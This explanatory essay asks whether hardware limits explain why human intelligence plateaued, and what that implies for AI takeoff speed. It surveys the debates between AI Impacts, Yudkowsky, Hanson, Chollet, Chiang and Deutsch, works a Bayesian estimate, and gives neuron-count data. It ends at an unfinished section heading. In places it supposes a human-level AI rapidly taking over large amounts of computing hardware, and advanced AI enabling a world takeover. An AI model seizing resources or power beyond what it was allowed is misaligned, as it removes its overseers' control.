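# Why human-level intelligence did not quickly lead to far greater intelligence, and whether hardware limits explain it

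## The observation and the hardware explanation

Humans have general intelligence, meaning they can learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. They are probably nowhere near the most intelligent thing that could exist, yet in the roughly 300,000 years since the species appeared, individual people have not become far more intelligent. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this history because it is the only known case of a general intelligence coming into existence. If human intelligence plateaued for a reason that applies to any mind, AI may plateau too. But we can learn little about machines from the human case if the reason is peculiar to brains.

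AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, reasoned in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that if an ideal artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be much smarter than a person, then people show that a lesser general intelligence can work. It added that people also seem to show that human-level intelligence can develop without "immediately tending to have far superior intelligence". The review says this is "usually explained by hardware limitations", but doesn't argue for or against that explanation.

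### The argument that AI might "start high"

AI Impacts made the two observations in reply to an argument that it called "starting high". The argument depends on a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. Chess program ratings made such a jump in 2007, worth a bit over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem rare in technology. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but its search was unfinished.

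That count deliberately excludes jumps from zero, which happen whenever somebody builds the first of something. The number of such things goes from zero to one, which is more progress than in all of earlier history but usually of no interest. However, the first roller coaster also took "most joy caused by a roller coaster" from zero to some positive amount, and we can't infer from the rarity of ordinary discontinuities how large such first amounts can be. Some are small and others are large. The first aeroplane, for example, flew neither far nor fast, but it was already 40 feet wide.

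The first AGI might score highly on something that matters when there had been no score at all the day before. AI Impacts collected three reasons to expect this of AGI in particular. AGI would be an unusually new kind of thing. Its mature form would be so powerful that even a minimal form might be powerful. And there might be no versions of it that work, but badly. AI Impacts said it did not understand this last reason well enough to relay it, but guessed that the necessary insights might be so few that a partial system becomes complete almost at once, or that the precursors might be as useless as half a word processor. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that the first general AI would arrive already far above human level, with no period in which people share the world with machines of about their own ability.

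AI Impacts' main answer is that a machine with some new trait that could transform the economy would also raise older and broader measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and large jumps in such measures are rare. The human case is a separate, more direct argument. People tire, forget, and hold only four or five things in mind at a time, yet they still do physics, so general intelligence can exist in a poor but working form. Human intelligence also did not quickly become vastly better.

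Humans show that a modest general intelligence is possible, but AI Impacts cautioned that this does not make it particularly likely that AI will get there by way of human-like imperfections. A machine's weaknesses may be different from ours. The same review gives the example of a self-driving car, which might be very much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it is safe enough in all circumstances. Similarly, an AI that matched people at their strongest skills could already be far above them at many others when it arrived, so engineers might never build a modest general intelligence.

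Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, wrote that she started collecting arguments for a discontinuity in AI progress because the debate over whether advanced AI would let a small group take over the world had changed few minds. She found none of the arguments very compelling, but many people who had thought about the subject disagreed, so she concluded that she was probably missing things.

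### Sudden jumps and fast growth

AI could also go far beyond people without any jump, by improving fast. Human-level AI can do roughly all the intellectual work a capable person can do. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, and is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates a moderate takeoff with an AI that is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. In its fast scenario, AI may go from below human level to above it in only days.

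Expectations of a fast takeoff are nearly as old as computers. In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design or its successor's, and the improved system then does the same. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage quoted in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably"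 be an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating until capability is far above where it began.

The human plateau does not contradict Good's argument as he stated it in 1965, because his machine starts out well above every human. Later versions of the argument start at a lower level. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which *human-level* AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The human case is relevant evidence against that claim, since people have been at human level for a long time and no such chain has made their own minds far more capable.

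Good (1962) had already identified what people lacked. He imagined machines with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, and then of "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Newton did not know how his own brain worked, and could not have obtained a larger one even if he had.

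AI Impacts pointed out that an intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. Suppose a system's capability doubles in a year, again in six months, then in three, and so on. Ten doublings take just under two years and multiply capability about a thousandfold, without a break in the curve. Somebody who checked once a year would see what looked like a jump. The difference still matters because the earlier trend gives some warning of fast continuous growth, if only briefly, but none of a true jump. "Starting high" is a claim about a jump at the moment of arrival, while the hardware explanation mostly concerns what happens afterwards.

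### What "immediately" means

Whether people have stayed at human-level intelligence for a long or short time depends on the timescale used. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) cites fossils that put *Homo sapiens* in Africa more than 300,000 years ago. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) uses mutations in present-day genomes to estimate an average generation of 26.9 years, with a standard error of 3.4. At that rate, 300,000 years is about 11,000 generations, or 10,000 to 13,000 within one standard error. Natural selection therefore had thousands of generations to act and did not produce a species far beyond the human level.

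The same span is tiny on the scale of evolution. Nervous systems have existed for more than 500 million years, and *Homo sapiens* has been around for less than 0.1% of that time. Human-level intelligence is so recent that far greater intelligence has had almost no time to evolve.

Electronic computers are about 80 years old, or roughly three human generations. The length of an AI plateau equivalent to the human one depends heavily on how time is measured. If the plateau takes up the same share of those 80 years as *Homo sapiens* does of the history of nervous systems, it lasts about two weeks. If it instead takes 11,000 rounds of improvement, and AI developers complete one round a month, it lasts over 900 years. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that "not immediately" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what drives the improvement and how long each round takes.

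The start of the plateau is also uncertain. According to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, the oldest fossils of the *Homo sapiens* lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, already had brain volumes within today's range, but their braincases were elongated rather than globular like modern ones. Brain shape kept changing within the species, and brain function may have changed with it. If intelligence like ours appeared later than 300,000 years ago, the plateau is shorter, however its length is measured.

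### What "hardware" covers

Yudkowsky states the hardware explanation most clearly, in an argument for expecting an intelligence explosion. People invented agriculture, then science, then computers, and used the gains from each to invent more, but they could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms in their neural circuits. An AI could improve itself in all these ways, so its growth should be much steeper than the human record suggests.

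"Hardware" here bundles together several limits that need separate tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went through most of them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces:

- **Brain size.** A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons and is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. The skull sets a limit on volume, and cooling and development time may also matter in larger brains. Size alone cannot settle the matter, since a sperm whale's brain is five times as large as a human one.
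- **Energy supply.** Neurons need fuel, and the body has to find it as food. Bostrom lists metabolism next to skull volume as the most obvious limits on the number of neurons.
- **Signal speed.** Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, against some two billion cycles a second for a microprocessor. Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, so a brain in which any two points can exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres. That is still some eighty times the volume of a human brain, so delay by this standard would not have stopped brains from growing.
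- **No way to add parts.** The owner of a computer can attach more processors or memory, and supercomputers can fill a warehouse. A person keeps the brain that grew in childhood, and much of its architecture is fixed from birth or changes only slowly.

Writers often include two further limits that are not strictly hardware. The first is that nobody can copy a brain. A child is born helpless and without its parents' knowledge, whereas a program can run in as many copies as there are machines to hold it. The second is that nobody can edit a brain's design, for instance by adding neurons to one region of the cortex. Bostrom lists both under software. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* also separates them from hardware, placing improvement of one's own algorithms under self-improvement and copying under co-operation. More popular accounts tend to combine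 these limits with the hardware ones. For example, the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, describes possible minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and make copies of themselves.

In the broad sense, the hardware explanation is that humans did not go far beyond human level because nobody could enlarge, speed up, copy or rebuild the physical brain. The strict sense covers only size, energy, speed and the lack of room for extra parts, so it leaves out copying and editing. A thousand copies of Einstein might get through far more physics than one, but none would be smarter than the original, so the inability to copy brains better explains a limit on what people achieve together than a limit on individual minds. A system that can edit its own files also gains little if it cannot tell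 which changes would help.

### Rival explanations

The physical limits are real. It does not follow that they are what held people back, because other causes could have produced the same plateau, alone or together:

- **Weak selection.** Evolution favoured surviving and getting on with others in the short term and, as AI Impacts notes, does not appear to have aimed at the things people are now good at, so there may have been little pressure towards more intelligence.
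- **Too little time.** Evolution may still be on its way to something smarter, with 300,000 years too short for it to arrive.
- **Dependence on shared knowledge.** Human success may come less from individual brains than from language and the pooling of discoveries, in which case a better brain on its own would have gained its owner little.
- **The difficulty of improving intelligence at all.** In what Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", a scenario he sets out without endorsing, each equal gain in performance costs exponentially more computing power, and any mind that tries to improve itself soon stalls, whether it runs on neurons or on silicon.

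## Arguments about what the human case implies for AI

Writers who expect AI to improve quickly after reaching human level mostly agree with skeptics about human history, but the two groups disagree about which parts of it would apply to AI.

### People improved their tools but not their brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since 2008 that human history is a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve, because an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, which people have never been able to do.

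Yudkowsky supports this with a point from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Federal Reserve abandoned that goal to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Yudkowsky thinks trends in technology could shift in the same way, because they all come from a period when human brains did the research. Computer chips improved at a steady rate while the researchers' brains stayed the same, and he would expect a faster rate once AIs did the work.

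The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with him in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson pointed out that people have already tried to build tools that help them build better tools. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed this in 1962 and then led a skilled team that worked on it for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect more from a small group of AIs.

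Yudkowsky answered that the important factor is "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term.

Engelbart's team is not a direct test of Yudkowsky's claim, because the team members' brains never changed. Hanson's explanation could still apply to an AI, though. If building a better mind also takes thousands of small improvements, a few brilliant ideas won't improve an AI much, and it will improve quickly only if it can find the small improvements quickly.

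Yudkowsky also draws a stronger conclusion, that an AI would improve much faster than people have. This needs a further premise, that a mind gains a lot from the effort it puts into improving itself. The philosopher David Chalmers called one version of this premise the "proportionality thesis": within some class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If an AI becomes 10% more capable and uses this to make a successor that is 10% more capable again, and so on, capability grows without limit. But if each gain is only half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability levels off about 21% above where it started.

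We can't tell from human history which of these is right, because people have never gone through recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky accepts that there is little solid data on how human intelligence changes with added neurons, and that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions. His informal view is that, for a given amount of computing power, more minds are worth less than larger or faster minds, and better designed minds are worth the most. Hanson objected that we should test such ideas on cases with plenty of data before using them to predict something new.

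### One brain and a whole civilisation

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for deep learning, drew the opposite lesson in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued as follows:

1. Billions of people have lived, and none of them has designed a greater intelligence than their own without help.
2. If anyone ever builds such an intelligence, it will be the work of a whole civilisation, with its books, mathematics and computers.
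3. An AI slightly better than a person would be one more contributor to that civilisation.
4. Such an AI could not design a greater AI alone either, so AI would continue to improve at the pace of civilisation as a whole.

Chollet also argued that if the brain largely determined what somebody could achieve, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but in practice they don't. He put this down to upbringing and surroundings: "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He added that civilisation is already a self-improving system, and that its progress has been roughly linear.

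In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the differences between people are too small to show what is possible for minds in general. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, or ten thousand times faster. He also could not have had a complex mental ability that other people lack, because of how sexual reproduction works. If an ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex machinery therefore has to be almost universal in a species, and geniuses have slightly better versions of the same brain as everyone else.

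The same reasoning about chimpanzees would have led to a false conclusion, because people have walked on the Moon even though no chimpanzee, however clever, has built a rocket. Yudkowsky also mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

His reply also deals with John von Neumann, the mathematician he often uses as an example of the upper end of human intelligence. Even if a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's, running a million times faster, could achieve extraordinary things, von Neumann himself would have been no more impressive, since his brain was of ordinary size and ran at ordinary speed. His career therefore isn't evidence either way about whether much greater minds could do much more.

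I find these replies convincing against the argument from clever people.

They are less effective against Chollet's claim that an AI only *slightly* better than a person would be one contributor among many. Yudkowsky asks why an AI with a larger and faster brain, direct access to its own programmable hardware and perhaps a special talent for programming wouldn't get more done than human civilisation. Perhaps it would, but that machine is much more powerful than the one Chollet had in mind, and someone still has to show how a slightly better AI would turn into it.

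Speed is one possible route. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. He guessed that AI progress might then go only 50 times faster, because the researchers would often be waiting for their programs to finish. If the computers became 1,000 times faster while the researchers stayed the same, he guessed that progress would go at most five times faster. If these guesses are even roughly right, brains are a serious bottleneck in AI research, contrary to Chollet's view.

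The MIRI reply also questions how well people combine their efforts. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that people pool their thinking inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information, so one mind can beat a large group without matching its combined brain matter. But this was a single game of chess, and AI research is easier to divide into parts that thousands of people can work on for years.

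Some of the disagreement is about what counts as self-improvement. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology. People's techne has grown enormously without much change in their intelligence. Chollet counts this growth as recursive self-improvement and sees no explosion in it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops are everywhere and that some are far faster than others.

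In the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, according to Yudkowsky, and the total doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. With the same multiplication from immediate neutrons alone, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The example shows that predicting growth requires knowing how long each round takes as well as how much it adds, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. The rounds of human civilisation are slow, partly because every new person has to learn everything from the beginning.

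### Why people can't make themselves smarter

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in the *New Yorker* on 31 March 2021. Olsen writes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang was arguing against the idea that AI programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end. Chiang argues that even very clever people don't know how to make themselves more intelligent, so we have no reason to expect an AI of about human intelligence to do better. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a response to the article, he thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but in civilisation as a whole and not in individuals.

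Whether an AI would also fail to make itself far more intelligent depends on why people have failed. One possible reason is that people can't access or change the design of their brains, which is the hardware explanation in its broad sense. An AI might not have this problem. Another possible reason is that no mind understands intelligence well enough to improve a mind as good as itself, and an AI would share that problem. People have both problems, so we can't tell from their failure which one is responsible.

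Nobody designed the human brain, but people would have designed a human-level AI, and they would have known how to improve on the previous version. An AI that matched them at this work could continue from where they stopped, using only insights that people have already had. This is a reason to expect further improvement, but not necessarily fast improvement, since a single such AI would add only one more researcher to a large field.

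Improvement doesn't strictly require understanding either. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human brains after trying somewhere between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms, according to an estimate that Yudkowsky cites. The intelligence it produced along the way, such as that of *Homo erectus*, played no part in choosing later mutations. An AI that searched for changes to its own design could use each improvement in the next search, so it might need far fewer attempts.

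Yudkowsky considers two extremes in asking how clever an AI would have to be before improving itself set off an intelligence explosion. At one extreme is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run more efficiently. You can run it on itself, but doing so repeatedly doesn't set off an explosion. At the other extreme is an AI as good at computer science as von Neumann, running fast and in many parallel copies. If that AI couldn't design something better than itself, people couldn't either. Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold is somewhere in between, but says he is very uncertain. Chiang's argument is most convincing for systems near the compiler end of this range.

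### Just clever enough to start a civilisation

Chollet and Chiang both treat human intelligence as a guide to what a mind can do. In *Superintelligence*, however, Nick Bostrom suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). He says we filled this role because we got there first, not because we were especially suited to it.

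Suppose natural selection raises intelligence slowly, and a species needs some minimum level to start a technological civilisation. The first species to reach that level starts one, and its technology then develops much faster than its brains evolve. Soon afterwards, its members will find that they are only just clever enough to have started a civilisation. This would be true even if far greater intelligence were possible, so the human level is not evidence of a ceiling on intelligence.

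Human brains have had too little time to evolve much since farming began about 10,000 years ago. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, or more than 23,000 years at about 27 years per generation. People went from farming to computer engineering in less than half that time.

Bostrom's argument fits the earlier period less well. *Homo sapiens* existed for about 290,000 years before farming, which is long enough for a dozen such genes to spread one after another, and many can spread at once. If people were already clever enough to start a civilisation at the beginning of this period, the argument doesn't explain why they didn't become much cleverer before they started one. Perhaps they became clever enough only late in the period, or something else, such as hardware limits or weak selection, kept intelligence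 from rising.

Another selection effect could mislead us. Human-level intelligence may be extremely unlikely to evolve, but we would still find that it had evolved on our planet, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to ask. Yudkowsky compares evolution to lockpicking to explain how we might detect this. Many lockpickers each try to open five locks in five hours, though each lock takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if one lock is normally ten times harder than another. Similarly, on a planet where intelligence evolved, each extremely unlikely step should take up a sizeable part of the planet's history. The time between *Australopithecus*, an ape-like human ancestor, and *Homo sapiens* is too short for that, which suggests that no step between them was extremely unlikely.

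This suggests that the last stretch of evolution towards human intelligence did not depend on enormous luck, but it doesn't show that the next stretch would be equally easy. Yudkowsky says only that he knows of no reason why improvement should suddenly become much harder just above the human level.

### Minds that can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that, in one important respect, there is nothing above the human level. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that anyone can explain. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the main passages. Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. His answer has this structure:

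1. If our brains fall short only in speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we long have with pencil and paper.
2. If they fall short in some other way, then part of the world is inexplicable to us whatever tools we use, and Deutsch regards belief in such a realm as no better than belief in the supernatural.
3. So no other mind could understand something that people could never understand with the right tools.

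On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch said that all the hardware limits on people come down to speed and memory, and that people can use technology to extend both as far as any other entity can. He accepted that the limits matter in practice. For example, nobody could solve certain route-planning problems within the age of the universe.

Deutsch's view offers another explanation of the human plateau. If he is right, people didn't go on to a higher kind of intelligence because there isn't one, and AI couldn't reach one either. He expects every AI to be a person, in the sense of a general-purpose explainer.

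Yudkowsky objects to a similar idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which a theorem guarantees that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. The idea resembles a well-known result about computers, that one sufficiently general machine can simulate any other. Yudkowsky points out that this kind of generality is so easy to attain that even an immortal mouse would have it. An immortal and endlessly patient person who couldn't understand linear algebra could still simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an infinitely long paper tape. The person would still not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

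Deutsch could reply, as someone in the online discussion does on his behalf, that he means the ability to explain, which is more than the ability to compute. But then the theory of computation can't show that people have this ability, and another participant doubts that we could ever check. No human could name a counterexample, since it would have to be something no human could think of. Deutsch's case also depends on the claim that anything permanently beyond people would be inexplicable, but a mind with different basic concepts might be able to explain things that we could never understand.

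Even if people are universal explainers, a takeoff could still be fast. A mind no deeper than ours that ran a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to keep up. That assumes they could connect it to their own thinking well enough, since a computer on a desk does not make its owner's neurons faster. One participant in the discussion would count additions as part of his own mind if they worked seamlessly with his brain, but not if they remained external tools.

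### How much the plateau should change our minds

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong the evidence from the human plateau is. We start with estimates of how likely a fast and a slow takeoff are. We then ask how probable the plateau would be in each case, and shift towards the case that makes it more probable.

Suppose fast and slow takeoff seem equally likely before we consider human history. A "leap" means people going far beyond human-level intelligence, and a "barrier" means a limit peculiar to brains that made a leap impossible. Suppose that without a barrier, the probability of no leap is 0.1 if human-level minds tend to take off fast and 0.95 if they tend to take off slowly. With a barrier, the probability of no leap is 1 in both cases. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

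If *b* is the probability that there was a barrier, the probability of no leap is *b* + 0.1(1 − *b*) under fast takeoff and *b* + 0.95(1 − *b*) under slow takeoff. Because we began with even odds, the new probability of slow takeoff is the second number divided by their sum.

| Probability of a barrier | No leap, if takeoff is fast | No leap, if takeoff is slow | New probability of slow takeoff |
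|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.95 | about 90% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.975 | about 64% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.995 | about 52% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Suppose we start by giving slow takeoff a 50% probability. The plateau is strong evidence for slow takeoff if there was certainly no hardware barrier, but it leaves the probability at 50% if there certainly was one. Greater confidence in the barrier therefore never pushes the probability below 50%. The hardware explanation removes a piece of evidence against fast takeoff, but isn't itself evidence for it. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff needs a separate reason, such as evidence that minds get large returns from improving themselves.

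People who start with different views will also end up with different ones. For example, someone who thought fast takeoff four times as likely as slow would start with a 20% probability of slow takeoff. That probability would rise to about 70% if there was no barrier, and stay at 20% if there certainly was one.

The result also depends on the figure of 0.1. A leap may require a detailed understanding of how intelligence works, which people have lacked for nearly all of their history. If so, we wouldn't expect a leap even if minds can take off fast and brains are easy to change. Raising the 0.1 to 0.5 for this reason lowers the probability of slow takeoff without a barrier from 90% to about 66%.

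Choosing a high value for *b* because human intelligence plateaued would count the same fact twice. The plateau does make a barrier more likely, but how much more depends on what we already believe about takeoff. If we start with a 50% probability of a barrier, the plateau raises it to about 91% assuming a fast takeoff, but only to about 51% assuming a slow one. The hardware explanation will therefore seem obvious to people who already expect a fast takeoff and largely unnecessary to sceptics. To settle the matter, we need independent evidence about what limited human brains.

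The calculation also assumes that the barrier affects brains and not machines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics often argue hardware could limit AI too, because AI systems might not be able to build better chips fast enough to sustain very rapid progress. Forethought replies that better software could make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips. If AI does face its own barrier, a fast takeoff is less likely to begin with, regardless of what limited human intelligence.

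### Whether AI must pass through lesser minds

The existence of modest general minds like ours doesn't mean that AI developers will build such minds on the way to greater ones.

Deutsch expects AI to arrive in a single "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. He thinks a chatbot that gets better at imitating people gets no closer to thinking. If he is right, AI will not pass through a stage of being partly general. But the jump would end at a universal explainer, which Deutsch thinks people already are, so the first AI would be far more capable than people only if it were also much faster or had much more memory.

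General intelligence might also depend on one simple idea, so that AI becomes powerful as soon as somebody finds it. AI Impacts mentions one reason to suspect this, which is that evolution discovered intelligence relatively quickly. It was not persuaded, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps in technology are still rare. It gives a similar answer to the worry that AI's skills will be very uneven when it first matches people overall. A new kind of process is often just as uneven when it replaces an old one, and large jumps seldom follow. New technology can also usually work alongside people before it replaces them, so its strengths come into use gradually.

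AI could also pass quickly through levels of intelligence below human level. Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us, and because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure. He allows that the remaining distance could be much greater if the AI matched *Homo erectus* at many tasks without working anything like a *Homo erectus* brain. An AI below human level might even start the takeoff itself if it was poor at most things but unusually good at programming.

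The size of any jump depends on which systems people are already using when a better one arrives. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player. Its makers can copy it onto millions of computers at once, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so nothing dramatic happens. The arrival of human-level AI would be similarly undramatic if slightly weaker general systems were already in wide use. If there were none, it could take over a great deal of computing hardware very quickly.

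## Measurements of the brain: size, energy and speed

Biologists have measured the main things that may have limited human brains: their size, the food they need, the width of the birth canal, and the speed and noise of their cells. Each could have made a better brain either impossible or possible but with drawbacks. If a better brain was possible, it could have evolved as long as its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, so its absence may mean that our ancestors had too little to gain from it.

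### Counting neurons

For decades neuroscientists wrote that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, although nobody could point to a study that had counted them. The usual figure today is 86 billion. It comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator, which the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe how it works:

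1. Researchers cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent. This breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei floating free.
2. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope, and multiply up to the full volume.
3. They add an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons. The share of nuclei that it marks, out of at least 500, gives the proportion of cells that are neurons.

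Neurons are much denser in some parts of a brain than in others, so counting them in a few thin slices and multiplying is risky. Grinding the tissue into an even liquid avoids this problem.

Herculano-Houzel reviewed the results for many species in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Rodent species with more neurons also tend to have larger ones, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human brain, about 1.5 kilograms, would have about 12 billion neurons. Humans have about seven times that number, as expected for a primate brain of that weight. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable only for its number of neurons.

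This is evidence against the idea that human-level intelligence required a special kind of brain that evolution could not improve further. If human intelligence came from enlarging an ordinary primate brain, enlarging it more might have increased intelligence further. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a 3.65-kilogram brain that followed the primate rule would have 212 billion neurons. But no primate has a brain near that size, so we don't know that the rule would still hold.

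The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it is an average over the brains of four men. With so few brains, the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. Among the women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. The uncertainty matters little here, because even 61 billion is about twice the 33 billion that Herculano-Houzel predicts for a gorilla.

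### Elephants and whales

Elephants and many whales have larger brains than people, so the skull is not a fixed limit on brain size. But none of these animals has shown anything like human intelligence, and their neuron counts may help explain why.

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. They suggest that the extra neurons may help an elephant use its trunk or communicate with very low sounds. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most closely associated with reasoning, weighed twice as much as a person's but had a third as many neurons.

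| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 28 billion (predicted) | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The ranking in the last column fits what we know of these animals' abilities better than a ranking by brain weight does. For example, elephants are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.

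The whale figures are in dispute. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. They used stereology, in which researchers count the cells in small, randomly placed parts of thin slices and scale up. Their estimate is almost twice the human number by the same method, and they concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people are cleverer than whales. Herculano-Houzel's group expects a pilot whale to have only about 3 billion cortical neurons.

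Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, whereas an earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion for the species. They attribute the higher figure to sparse sampling, because the earlier researchers counted at most 215 neurons per brain and, by their estimate, fewer than one per area examined.

Chance alone can't explain such large gaps. Counting about 200 cells gives a random error of roughly 7%, and the estimates for all ten of Mortensen's pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. If the lower figures are right, a consistent bias must have raised the higher ones. Avelino-de-Souza's lower figure seems more likely. It comes from half the brain of a single whale, but it fits the pattern in related land mammals, and the two methods agree on other brains when researchers sample enough tissue. Using both methods on the same whale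 brain would test this directly.

Both the low and the high counts of cortical neurons in elephants and whales are evidence against size alone as the source of intelligence. If the low counts are right, these animals have big brains but fewer cortical neurons than we do, so we can learn little from them about what a primate brain with 30 billion cortical neurons would do. If the high counts are right, a brain can have more cortical neurons than ours without being more intelligent, so extra neurons would not have been enough to take people beyond the human level.

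### The cost of feeding a brain

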